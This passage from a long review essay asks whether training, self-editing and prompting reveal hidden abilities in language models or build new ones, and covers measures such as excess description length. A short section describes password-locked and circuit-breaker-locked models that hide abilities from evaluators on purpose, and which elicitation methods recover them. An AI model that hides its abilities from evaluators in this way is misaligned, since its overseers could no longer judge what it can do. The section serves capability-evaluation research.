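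Random rewards are a clearer case. Shao and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for training with correct rewards (recounted in Syed, 2026, *A Bias in Disguise*). Shao and colleagues suggested that the training algorithm strengthens whatever a model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, even when it can't run the code, and its answers are more accurate when it writes code. Training with random rewards made it write code more often.

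Researchers dispute how general this is. Random rewards did little for models from the Llama and OLMo families. Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that Qwen's gains on MATH-500 were suspect because the model had probably seen the problems in pre-training. Qwen could often complete a problem's exact wording when given the first part. Random rewards did not help it on newly generated arithmetic problems, although correct rewards did. TTRL's gains are less confined to Qwen, since Zuo and colleagues reported gains for a Llama model too.

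Qwen's gains from random rewards don't show that training built a new ability, whether they came from a habit of writing code or from memorised problems. A random reward carries no information about the right answer, so the mathematics can't have come from the reward. The failure of random rewards in other model families supports this conclusion. A training signal that taught mathematics should help those models too, but one that only strengthens existing habits will help only models whose habits are already useful.

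### Abilities hidden on purpose

Nobody knows for certain which abilities an ordinary model had before the training. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability in a model, as Greenblatt and Roger did with their password-locked models. When they had no demonstrations and could only grade the models' attempts, reinforcement learning still often recovered the ability, but less reliably than training on demonstrations did.

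*The Elicitation Game* (2025) hides abilities more thoroughly than ordinary password-locking does, using a method based on circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the internal states that lead to unwanted outputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both these models and ordinary password-locked ones, but activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal states as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability hidden by the circuit-breaking method.

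An evaluator without the password might wrongly conclude that the training had taught the model to program. But these locks are artificial. They use a little extra training to hide an intact ability, while a model that fails for ordinary reasons may have only parts of the ability.

### Edits without training

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT had one language model, GPT-6 Astra, repair another, Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model about a thirtieth the size of the one Fan and colleagues studied. Astra could inspect the small model's weights, change them directly, and run the model up to 50 times on practice problems, but it couldn't use gradients.

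The small model tended to repeat itself. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, and it scored 7.9%. Astra traced the repetition to one direction u in the model's internal vectors, to which two layers were contributing. It changed 131,072 weights in those layers, about 0.016% of the total. Syed reconstructed the edit from the published weights:

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

If u has length 1, this multiplies these weights' contribution along u by −5, so a contribution of 2 becomes −10, and leaves the other directions unchanged. The score rose to 48.1%, and the share of answers that reached the limit fell to 33.1%.

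Takehi and colleagues wrote that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". They also tried the procedure on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops. Its score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* (2026). The small gain fits the idea that Astra removed an obstacle, though Gemma is also a smaller and weaker model and may have had little ability to release.

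In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 in place of Astra. Claude raised the small Qwen model's score from 6.7% to 58.1%, but with a different edit, which changed how readily the model writes "Wait" and how readily it stops thinking, and scaled one of the last layers. The scaling has the same effect as raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. The scaling on its own accounted for about a third of the gain in mathematics. Users can change the temperature without editing the weights, so this part of the permanent edit only did what an ordinary setting can already do.

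Syed instead used ordinary training on as few as 140 weights, with the model's own correct answers as data. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the score rose from 15.4% to 39.0%. But the unedited model already scored 41.0% when it answered without its separate thinking phase. Syed judges that such edits "make thinking mode usable but add little reasoning ability". Training 1,398 weights chosen for their large gradients gave 42.9%, while training the same number at random positions gave only 16.3%, so random parameters, which worked in the NeurIPS paper on elicitation, don't fix every failure.

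One of Syed's edits amounted to adding the same three vectors every time the model ran. On a sample of 96 problems, the unedited model scored 11.5%, the edited model scored 42.7%, and the unedited model with the three vectors added from outside scored 45.8%. A developer could build those vectors into the weights, or leave the weights unchanged and add the vectors through the harness, and the model would gain the same thing either way.

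Astra's edit is harder to dismiss. With the longer limit, it scored 52.1% in Syed's own test, and 62.2% when combined with a weakened version of one of Syed's edits. Both scores are well above the original model's 41.0% without thinking. Syed suggests that Astra's edit may improve the reasoning itself, while the other edit makes the model stop when it is done. Alternatively, the original model may have learned to reason at length but rarely reached the end. The second explanation seems more likely because neither edit drew on new mathematical material from outside, but the scores alone don't show which is correct.

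The same technique can also add a new skill. Kundu gave Claude the rules of Go on a small board and had it write a network of 1.48 million weights from scratch, with no training and no trial runs. The network won between 85% and 94% of its games against each of three trained but weak opponents. The network had no earlier Go skill to reveal, so its skill came from Claude.

### What did the self-edited model gain?

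The best edit in Fan and colleagues' self-editing experiment only raised one setting, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in each of the 27B model's 48 linear-attention layers. This took the model from 57.2% to 63.8% on unseen problems. The model's explanation was that the edit makes these layers forget faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. Another session produced a quite different edit that also helped, which changed a single layer near the end of the network.

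An answer counted only if the model finished thinking within 16,384 tokens. Dividing the share of correct answers by the share of finished ones gives the accuracy among finished answers:

| | Original | Edit to one layer | Edit to 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 57.2% | 61.3% | 63.8% |
| Answers that ran out of tokens | 33.6% | 28.8% | 26.1% |
| Correct among finished answers | 86% | 86% | 86% |

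The edited models finished more often but were no more accurate when they did. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop, so endless repetition was a small part of the problem. Most of the other unfinished answers were too long.

This looks much more like removing an obstacle than adding new mathematics. However, the extra finished answers probably came from harder problems, which take the model more tokens, and accuracy didn't fall. The edited model may therefore reason more efficiently. A chess player who learns to play as well in five minutes as she used to in ten has improved, but she doesn't understand chess more deeply. A test with a much higher token limit would help to distinguish greater efficiency from new mathematics. If the original model solved the same problems with more tokens, the edit only made it faster.

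Fan and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which the damaged model clearly had the ability beforehand. They replaced eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of the model, and the copy's accuracy fell from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupted, examined the copy and found a weight 1,397 times as large as the typical weight in the same matrix. It capped the extreme weights in that matrix and 19 others, and the copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%.

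The repair restored none of the original values. The session had used only mathematics problems in text, but accuracy on six sets of problems with images also rose, from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. A rule for capping large numbers contains nothing about images, so the ability to interpret them must have survived in the rest of the network. It is hard to argue that help built the abilities it restores when they have nothing to do with its content.

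### A grammar book in the prompt

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a set of translated sentences, and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of characters matched a reference translation. The best model scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned the language from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

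None of this help lasted beyond the session, but it clearly added something new. A model can't work out the Kalamang word for a particular fish from general knowledge, or guess the colours in an ARC puzzle.

Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the improvement in translation came from the grammar book's example sentences with translations, and hardly any from its grammatical explanations. The explanations helped more with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical. When translating, the model seems to have relied on words and patterns it picked up from the examples, much as a translation program does in training, rather than on applying the rules. Aycock and colleagues got comparable results by fine-tuning a small translation model without a grammar book.

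The language model could already learn from translated sentences, but, as with CompressARC, being able to learn a skill doesn't mean already having it.

Later work has moved what a model learns from a prompt directly into its weights. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), an editor model receives another model's weights and sixteen worked examples. It may run the other model at most fifty times and can't use gradients. It must edit the weights so that the other model can later do the task the examples demonstrate without seeing them. If it succeeds, the effect lasts longer, but the examples contain no more information than they did in the prompt.

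### Sorting the cases

The table applies the three questions to these cases and to some from earlier sections. The answers in the last column are judgements about the evidence.

| Help | Weights changed? | Effect lasts? | Something added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang materials in the prompt | No | No | Yes, mainly words and patterns from translated sentences |
| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, kept during an ARC-AGI-3 game | No | Until the game ends | Yes, facts about the game that the model discovered |
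| GPT-4o's saved program for the Game of 24 | No | While the file is available | Yes, a method the model worked out once |
| Skills that agents wrote before trying a task | No | While the files are available | No benefit on average |
| CompressARC's training on one puzzle | Yes | No | Yes, the puzzle's rule |
| Llama's training on one ARC puzzle | Yes | No | Probably, along with use of existing ability |
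| Distilling a manual into an adapter | Yes, if the adapter counts | While the adapter is attached | Yes, the manual's contents |
| Self-written lessons in SEAL, from Zweiger and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with some forgetting | Yes, facts from the passage |
| Fine-tuning a password-locked model | Yes | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Training 13 parameters with TinyLoRA | Yes | Yes | At most 208 bits |
| Reinforcement learning with random rewards | Yes | Yes | No mathematics from the rewards |
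| Astra's edit of the small Qwen model | Yes | Yes | Probably little; mainly an obstacle removed |
| The 27B model's edit of itself | Yes | Yes | Perhaps efficiency, but probably no new mathematics |
| The repair of the damaged copy | Yes | Yes | No, it restored abilities the model had before |
| Claude's Go network | Yes | Yes | Yes, the whole skill |

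## Can the difference between revealing and building be measured?

For ordinary fine-tuning, researchers can often tell whether training revealed an ability or built it by measuring how much information the model takes from its training examples. Bringing out an ability the model already has takes far fewer bits than building a new one. The method is harder to apply to a system that learns by writing notes, and it can mislead when a system works something out for itself, because little of the information then comes from outside.

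### Paying for each answer

Donoway and colleagues call their measure excess description length, or EDL. It relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model assigns probability p to the correct answer, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to transmit that answer. An answer with probability 1/16 takes 4 bits, and one with probability 71% takes about half a bit. This number of bits is also the model's loss on the answer.

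Suppose Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have an identical one. Both have a copy of the original, and Bob has the training questions but not the answers. Alice could send him billions of weights, but it may be much cheaper to send the answers:

1. Each copy of the model predicts the answer to the first question.
2. Alice sends the correct answer in a code based on this prediction, which costs as many bits as the model's loss.
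3. Alice and Bob train their copies on the answer in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical.
4. They move on to the next question.

At the end, Bob has all the answers and can finish any further training by himself. But not every bit Alice sent has taught the model something useful. Some answers stay partly unpredictable however long the model trains, and she has paid for that unpredictability too. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the same number of new answers would cost under the finished model:

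EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n·L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples. EDL is the area between the curve of per-example losses and a horizontal line at the final test loss.

If the answers are coin flips, each takes 1 bit to encode however much the model has trained. A hundred of them take 100 bits and a hundred new ones would take another 100, so the EDL is zero. The model may memorize the flips, but this doesn't help it predict new ones.

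### Why one value is not enough

In the invented example below, two models start with the same loss of 4 bits. The first has a latent ability and the second has to learn the task from scratch.

| Examples | Ability | Loss on each answer, in bits | Final test loss | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Revealed | 4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 − 2.0 = 3.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | Built | 4.0, 3.6, 3.1, 2.7 | 2.5 | 13.4 − 10.0 = 3.4 | 0.85 |
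| 8 | Revealed | as above, then 0.5 four more times | 0.5 | 7.5 − 4.0 = 3.5 | 0.44 |
| 8 | Built | as above, then 2.3, 1.9, 1.4, 1.0 | 0.8 | 20.0 − 6.4 = 13.6 | 1.70 |

After four examples, the two EDLs are almost equal. After eight, the EDL for revealing is still 3.5 bits, while the EDL for building has risen to 13.6. Both models have improved by a similar amount, but building took about four times as much information. A single EDL value can hide this difference, which appears in how EDL grows with the number of examples.

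One example can be enough for the first model because it only has to learn which of its abilities the task calls for. Donoway and colleagues point out that someone who asks "What is 2 + 2?" might want the answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one worked example settles which. (They also suggest that a yes-or-no answer can give a model more than one bit of information about the underlying rule. A single unexpected answer can, but the average can't exceed one bit.)

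Even the curve can mislead an evaluator who looks at the wrong part of it. Suppose a task consists of K separate facts, each example teaches one fact at random, and knowing a fact saves Δ bits whenever it comes up. Donoway and colleagues show that the expected EDL per example is then about

(KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

With 100 facts worth 3 bits each, this is 0.26 bits after 20 examples and rises to 0.9 after about 180. It then falls to 0.3 after 1,000, because most later examples repeat facts the model already knows. An evaluator who started with several hundred examples would see only the fall, which she would also expect from a latent ability.

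EDL also depends on the choice of test questions. An ability that saves 3 bits but applies to only 1% of the questions contributes 0.03 bits per example. A dangerous ability could easily be this specialized, and it would barely change EDL on a broad test. The answer format can also affect the early part of the curve, because a model that has to begin every reply with "The answer is" quickly learns to do so. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

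### What the experiments found

The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests these predictions on real models. The models included Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

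As the number of examples grew, EDL per token fell steadily if the models already had the relevant ability, but first rose if they had to learn it. In many cases of revealing, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring the model much of the way to its best achievable performance. When the researchers shuffled the answers, EDL fell to nearly zero, as in the coin-flip example.

In the most convincing experiment, the researchers changed what a model knew beforehand. They first taught it a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then measured EDL on a related task. The task now looked like a case of revealing, and the information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Since the task was the same, the change must have come from the earlier teaching. This is much better evidence than a correlation between low EDL and tasks that researchers believe a model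 can already do.

The experiments also measured how much information an adapter can absorb before it does clearly worse than full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for revealing and more than 1 bit for building. Surprisingly, the limit depends on the task as well as the adapter, and Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical reason is still an open question. Both limits are far below the 16 bits that each of TinyLoRA's 13 parameters can hold.

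### Rare behaviour and accessible support

EDL measures how much a model has to learn, whereas Li and Liu start from what it could do before training. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce within a limited budget. The limit matters because a language model gives almost every string of text a probability above zero. It could in principle produce a proof of an unsolved theorem by chance, but this would take impractically long. Li and Liu count training as revealing if it makes behaviours within the accessible support more reliable, and as building if it adds new behaviours to that set.

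They use a formula to show how large a gain revealing can produce. Much reinforcement learning of language models maximizes a reward R minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, p₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

q*(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

so training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Li and Liu call this a free-energy account, because physicists use the same mathematics to describe the balance between energy and entropy. For two answers a and b, the formula gives

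log [q*(a|x)/q*(b|x)] = log [p₀(a|x)/p₀(b|x)] + [R(x,a) − R(x,b)]/β

A rare answer overtakes a common one when its advantage in reward, divided by β, outweighs its disadvantage in probability.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.5, the formula raises the success rate from 0.1% to only 0.7%. With β = 0.2 it becomes 13%, and with β = 0.1 it becomes 96%. Even in the last case, the training has made a rare behaviour common, although the result looks like a new ability. The original model already had a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts.

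The factor cannot lift a probability of zero, and in practice training can't strengthen a behaviour that never appears in its samples, since that behaviour never earns a reward. Li and Liu distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | Before training | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model already produces the behaviour regularly | Training makes it more reliable |
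| Tail reweighting | The behaviour appears only in a large number of samples | Training finds and rewards the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Success needs a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling rarely completes | The system changes how it makes attempts, for instance by saving partial solutions or using tools |
| Unsupported | The model never produces the behaviour | Developers supply new information or change the model |

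In the first two regimes, training only reveals existing ability. Building new ability requires a change in what the model can reach, as in barrier-crossing discovery. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help build new ability, but they attribute that ability to rewards combined with search, tools or interaction, not to rewards alone.

An evaluator can test for tail reweighting by sampling the original model many times and checking whether any attempt succeeds. The result depends on how many samples she takes. A behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts and about a 95% chance in 3,000. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no unique estimator.

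Lucky guesses are another problem for sampling. Both models in the invented EDL example begin with a loss of 4 bits, so each gives the right answer a probability of one in 16. With a few dozen attempts per question, the model that knows nothing would look as capable as the one with the latent ability. Sampling is therefore more informative for long proofs and programs, which a model is very unlikely to guess. EDL suits tasks with short answers and plenty of examples.

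### Measuring a system that keeps changing

Both criteria compare a trained system with a fixed starting point, θ₀ for EDL and p₀ for accessible support. A system that learns during the evaluation moves this point. Suppose the evaluator measures the second model in the invented example again, starting after its eighth example. Its loss is now about 0.8 bits and can't fall much further, so the new EDL could be close to zero. If she didn't know about the first test, she might conclude that the model had the ability all along.

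EDL also depends on how the system learns. If a developer cuts the learning rate to a tenth, the losses usually fall more slowly and add up to a larger total, even though the model's initial knowledge is the same. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence appropriate because training methods differ in efficiency, but they recommend holding the method fixed in any comparison. That is difficult with a system like Lu and Kankanhalli's Agentic-TTT, which chooses its own training method for each question.

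A single ARC puzzle provides too little data to calculate EDL for test-time training, because EDL requires enough examples to plot a curve and some new ones to measure the final loss. Rotated and recoloured copies of the puzzle don't solve this because they aren't independent examples.

### Counting bits in notes

Many changing systems keep their weights fixed and store what they learn as text. The published definition of EDL covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't apply to them directly, but one can extend it. Let Mᵢ be the system's notes after i examples and M* its final notes. Then

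EDL_notes = Σ ℓ(θ₀, Mᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n·L_test(θ₀, M*)

The weights stay at θ₀, and the notes take the role that the changing weights had before. The Alice and Bob story still makes sense as long as their two systems write identical notes when they see the same answer.

This extension has some theoretical support. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) uses the same kind of running total to analyse models that learn from examples in a prompt. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) treats learning from a context and fine-tuning on it as two ways of encoding the same material, and measures a context's value by the number of bits it saves. Neither result shows that the EDL patterns from fine-tuning also appear in systems that write and search their own notes, so this still needs testing.

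The length of the notes is a poor substitute for the calculation, because ten thousand words of obvious advice may save no bits and a short program may save many. The calculation is also harder in practice for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of a final answer depends on all the chains of reasoning that could lead to it. An evaluator can only estimate that probability by running the model repeatedly.

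A more basic problem arises when nobody supplies the answers. GPT-4o saved its program for the Game of 24 without ever seeing a correct solution, so Alice would have had no labels to send. The EDL formula would have had nothing to count, even though the program let the model solve almost every puzzle.

### Self-play and the missing bits

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, is an extreme case. It learned to play better than any human without studying human games, using only the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are short. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard information theory has trouble with this, because its main measures imply that a deterministic calculation can't add a meaningful amount of information to what it starts with. By those measures, the trained network should contain hardly more information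 than the rules.

Finzi and colleagues reply that these measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. They propose epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. The area under the loss curve and above the final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity and is almost the same as EDL. By this measure, computation can create information. For example, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but a player who knows only the rules still has most of chess to learn.

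An evaluator therefore has to decide which bits to count. AlphaZero learns a great deal if she counts what the network absorbs from playing against itself, but almost nothing if she counts only what people supplied. A low count of human-supplied bits does not show that the ability was latent, because AlphaZero started with random weights.

### Searching for a single solution

TTT-Discover, from Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, brings the same problem to language models. It trains a model on one unsolved problem in order to find one very good solution. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a checker that could score any proposed solution. The method works as follows:

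1. The system picks eight starting points from a store of its earlier solutions, favouring those with high scores.
2. The model writes 64 attempts from each, 512 in all.
3. The checker scores the attempts, and the system adds them to the store.
4. The system updates an adapter, giving the most weight to the best attempts.
5. It repeats this 50 times and returns the best solution it has found.

One run takes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500. The update in step 4 weights each attempt in proportion to exp(βR), the same exponential form as in Li and Liu's formula, except that here a larger β puts more emphasis on reward. Each update only reweights what the model can already produce, but the next round starts from a changed model and often from a better solution.

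In one problem, from the mathematician Paul Erdős, the solver splits the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, subtracts each number in B from each number in A, and counts how often each difference occurs. For the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1,2} and {3,4} give the difference −2 twice, while {1,4} and {2,3} give no difference more than once. The task is to find how small the largest count can be, as a fraction of n, when n is very large. The best human construction showed that the answer is at most 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that prompts frozen models, had lowered this bound to 0.380924. TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876.

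This bound was new, so the model cannot have remembered it. But 25,600 independent attempts by the frozen model reached 0.380906, which also beat the earlier record. By Li and Liu's criterion, breaking the record was already within the model's accessible support at that budget.

The results were very different when the task was to write fast code for a graphics chip. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the two main parts of their method separately, with the same number of attempts each time. The table gives the best program's running time in microseconds. The best human entry took 1,371.

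| | Each attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on stored solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights trained during the search | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training alone made almost no difference. Reusing solutions made the code more than twice as fast without changing the weights, and training then cut the remaining time by 42%. This fits Li and Liu's description of barrier-crossing discovery, in which a system must keep its partial successes to reach the final one. But the figures come from single runs, and *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) points out that the comparison with independent attempts did not use equal total computation. In that paper's coding experiments, which used only 320 attempts, test-time training worked best after one or two updates, and further updates made the model worse.

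Whether TTT-Discover built an ability depends on what the budget includes. If the budget covers only independent samples, the fast program was far beyond the original model's reach. If it also covers $500 worth of search and training, the original model could already reach it. Li and Liu allow both readings, since they include search and optimization in the budget that defines accessible support but also describe search as a way to expand that support. Anyone who claims that an ability is new therefore needs to state the budget.

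Finding a new solution is also different from gaining a new ability. Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted one excellent solution and did not need the trained model to do well on average or on other problems. Anyone can now copy the fast program into a prompt, but their model may still be unable to write another one for a different task.

### Separate budgets for information and computation

TTT-Discover's mathematical problems require very little outside information. A short formula determines the score of every possible construction, so anyone with the formula and enough computing power could work out all 25,600 scores. The coding problem is slightly different because the running times also reveal facts about the chip. Both kinds of problem mostly require computation.

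Computation can vary widely while the outside information stays the same. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept TTT-Discover's search but replaced the weight updates with written notes. One file collects practical lessons from failed and successful programs, and another collects ideas that improved the score. On a problem about how a function overlaps with itself, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model needed about 29 × 10¹⁸ calculations with weight updates and 4.5 × 10¹⁸ with notes. The notes version also found a slightly better solution.

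Notes did better than training on all five mathematical problems that Liu and colleagues tried. With gpt-oss-120b, they lowered the bound in Erdős's problem to 0.380862. Combining notes with training did worse than notes alone on both problems where they tried it. The differences in score are small, and the training scores come from the earlier papers. Liu and colleagues also didn't test the coding problem, where training had helped most. Still, their results suggest that a system can make discoveries of this kind without changing its weights, as long as it keeps what it has learned from earlier attempts.

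The two budgets give four combinations:

| | Little computation | Much computation |
|---|---|---|
| **Little outside information** | One example that reveals a latent ability | AlphaZero's self-play, or TTT-Discover on a mathematical problem |
| **Much outside information** | A grammar and translated sentences in a prompt | Pre-training |

EDL leaves computation out by design. Donoway and colleagues describe it as measuring the information a procedure needs under any limit on computing power, and when they discuss safety, they compare models that used equal amounts of computation. Their warning that people with few resources could bring out a latent ability therefore depends on the ability needing both little information and little computation. An ability that needs few bits but an enormous search may be out of reach for most people, though a large search can also be cheap. A TTT-Discover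 run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500, which would not be much of an obstacle to someone who had a way to score the attempts.

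## How can an evaluator tell a hidden ability from one just acquired?

An evaluator can often tell a hidden ability from a new one by saving a copy of the system, giving identical copies different experiences and comparing their scores. Psychologists have never been able to do this, because they can't return a child to the state she was in before a lesson, or even a test. Researchers have therefore spent about a century working out what they can infer about learners who keep changing. Most of their methods also apply to AI systems that learn while they run, and some work better on those systems than on people.

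### Tests that teach

In an ordinary test, which psychologists call static, the examiner gives no feedback. *Dynamic assessment as a predictor of reading development* (Dixon, Oxley and colleagues, 2022) describes two problems with using static tests to predict how well young children will learn to read. Many children score near zero before reading lessons begin, so the test can't distinguish between them. A low score may also mean only that a child has had few chances to learn. Dynamic assessment instead measures how the child responds to teaching.

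The simplest format is test-teach-retest, in which the gain between the two tests measures learning. One test that Dixon and colleagues reviewed used a computer game to teach Dutch children which speech sounds go with unfamiliar Hebrew letters. The children then had three minutes to read as many Dutch words as they could in the new script.

With graduated prompts, the examiner gives increasingly explicit hints and counts how many the child needs. *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions* (Büchli, Beckmann and Troche, 2026) describes a test that uses puzzles in which a child works out how a figure changes along one row and applies the same change to the next. After one mistake on a practice item, the child learns only that the answer was wrong and tries again. After a second, she gets an explanation of the rule she misapplied, after a third, a demonstration of all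 the rules, and after a fourth, the answer. Of two children who fail the same puzzle unaided, one may succeed after the first hint while the other needs the whole series. The first hint contains almost nothing about the rule, so a child who needs only that probably had most of the ability already.

A transfer task uses new problems that need the same skill. In another of the reading tests, children learned to read nonsense words such as "vop", "vope" and "vopping", and had to read five out of six untaught ones before moving on. A child who had only memorised the taught words would fail.

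In a delayed retest, the examiner tests again days or weeks later. Büchli and colleagues randomly assigned 279 Swiss schoolchildren to hints from a computer, hints from a person, or a static test with no hints, and gave all of them the static test two weeks later. The children who had received hints did better than those who hadn't, and those given hints by a person did best. All three groups had seen the puzzles before, so the difference came from the hints and the extra practice that went with them.

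### Learning without showing it

A learner can acquire an ability long before showing it. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) describes the classic evidence, a rat experiment that Tolman and Honzik published in 1930. The rats explored a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end and made the fewest errors over the whole period. A second group never found food and made the most. A third group found food only from day 11 on. Until then, these rats made as many errors as the second group, but once food appeared, their errors fell almost immediately to about the level of the first group.

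Food at the end of a maze carries no information about the route, so the rats must have learned it during ten days of apparently aimless wandering. The food gave them a reason to use what they had learned. Psychologists call this latent learning. Later experiments found it after only 30 minutes of exploration, and in children as young as three.

An evaluator would say that the food revealed the ability rather than built it. But the rats didn't start with the ability, since even those that found food from the first day needed practice to run the maze well. The delayed group therefore acquired it between days 1 and 10 and showed it from day 11. An ability can be both new and hidden, so an evaluator who asks only whether the food revealed it on day 11 won't learn when the rats acquired it.

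Results like these led psychologists to distinguish learning, a relatively permanent change in what someone knows or can do, from performance, what an observer can measure during practice. A score taken straight after teaching is a poor guide to what will last. It can understate learning, as in a 1969 experiment on ladder climbing, where people who had little rest between attempts climbed fewer rungs in training than people who rested more, but caught up on a later test, when they were no longer tired. It can also overstate learning, because repeating the same exercise over and over usually raises scores on the day, while spreading practice out usually leads to better retention.

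### The effect of having taken the test before

People tend to do better on a test simply because they have taken it before. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) pooled results from 107 samples totalling 134,436 people and found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 60th percentile. The improvement was larger when people had coaching or took an identical version of the test. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) analysed results from 153,185 people and found no further gains after the third test.

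A review of earlier work in *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* gives three possible causes of improvement on retesting. The ability itself may have grown, irrelevant influences such as nervousness may have faded, or the person may have learned tricks that work only on this test. The first builds new ability, while the second reveals ability the person already had. Tricks are also new, but an evaluator can learn little from them about the ability the test is supposed to measure.

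Transfer tasks help identify tricks only if they differ enough from the original task. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, report that scores rise by an average of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people retake the identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take an alternative version. But if the alternative changes only surface features, the gain is often almost as large as on the identical test. They also report that retest gains don't seem to extend to broader abilities, which suggests that people mostly learn better strategies for one kind of question.

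Without a control group, a researcher can easily mistake gains from practice for gains from teaching. In *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample*, a study of about 40 people, the average score on a 26-item test rose from 3.65 to 6.48. But scores rose in all three groups, whether people received training, only practised or did neither, and the gains did not differ significantly. The study was small and may have missed a real benefit from training, but the rise in the trained group's scores was not enough to establish one.

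Practice can also hide a decline in ability. Elman, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *Practice effects persist over two decades of cognitive testing*, studied 1,608 American men who took a set of 30 cognitive measures up to four times over 20 years. A man whose memory was getting worse might still appear stable because he had seen the tests before. To estimate how the men would have scored at the same age without the earlier tests, which nobody could observe, Elman and colleagues recruited men of that age who had never taken them. Practice raised scores on 12 of the 30 measures at the first follow-up and still on 7 at the third. Correcting for it raised the share of men who met the criteria for mild cognitive impairment at the last round from 16.3% to 21%.

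Practice effects are also informative in themselves. *Beyond retest gains* (2026) studied 442 healthy adults and found that those whose memory scores improved more between the first two tests also tended to have better general cognitive performance. People who gain more from practice may be better at learning, which dynamic assessment tries to measure.

### Does response to teaching predict achievement?

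If dynamic assessment detects hidden potential, it should predict how children will do later, but the evidence for this is mixed. Dixon and colleagues cite a 2008 review of 24 studies in which static and dynamic scores predicted later achievement about equally well, and the two together predicted it better than static scores alone. In their own review of 18 studies of reading, dynamic tests explained 1% to 21% of the variation in how children's word-reading accuracy developed, beyond what static tests explained. For reading comprehension, tests of how children learn to use the meaningful parts of words explained an additional 4% to 33.4%.

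Those ranges run from almost useless to very useful. A companion review, *Does Dynamic Assessment Offer an Alternative Approach to Identifying Reading Disorder?*, found that as children got older, some dynamic tests seemed to predict less and static tests more. This makes sense, since after several years of school, what a child knows already reflects how well she learns. In the Swiss study, the hints worked, but scores on the dynamic versions predicted school grades no better than static scores did.

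A prediction can fail even when the potential was present. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment*, imagine a struggling pupil whose dynamic assessment shows a great deal of untapped potential. If her schooling stays the same, she will probably go on struggling, and a prediction that she will improve will be wrong. The later teaching therefore limits how well dynamic assessment can predict achievement.

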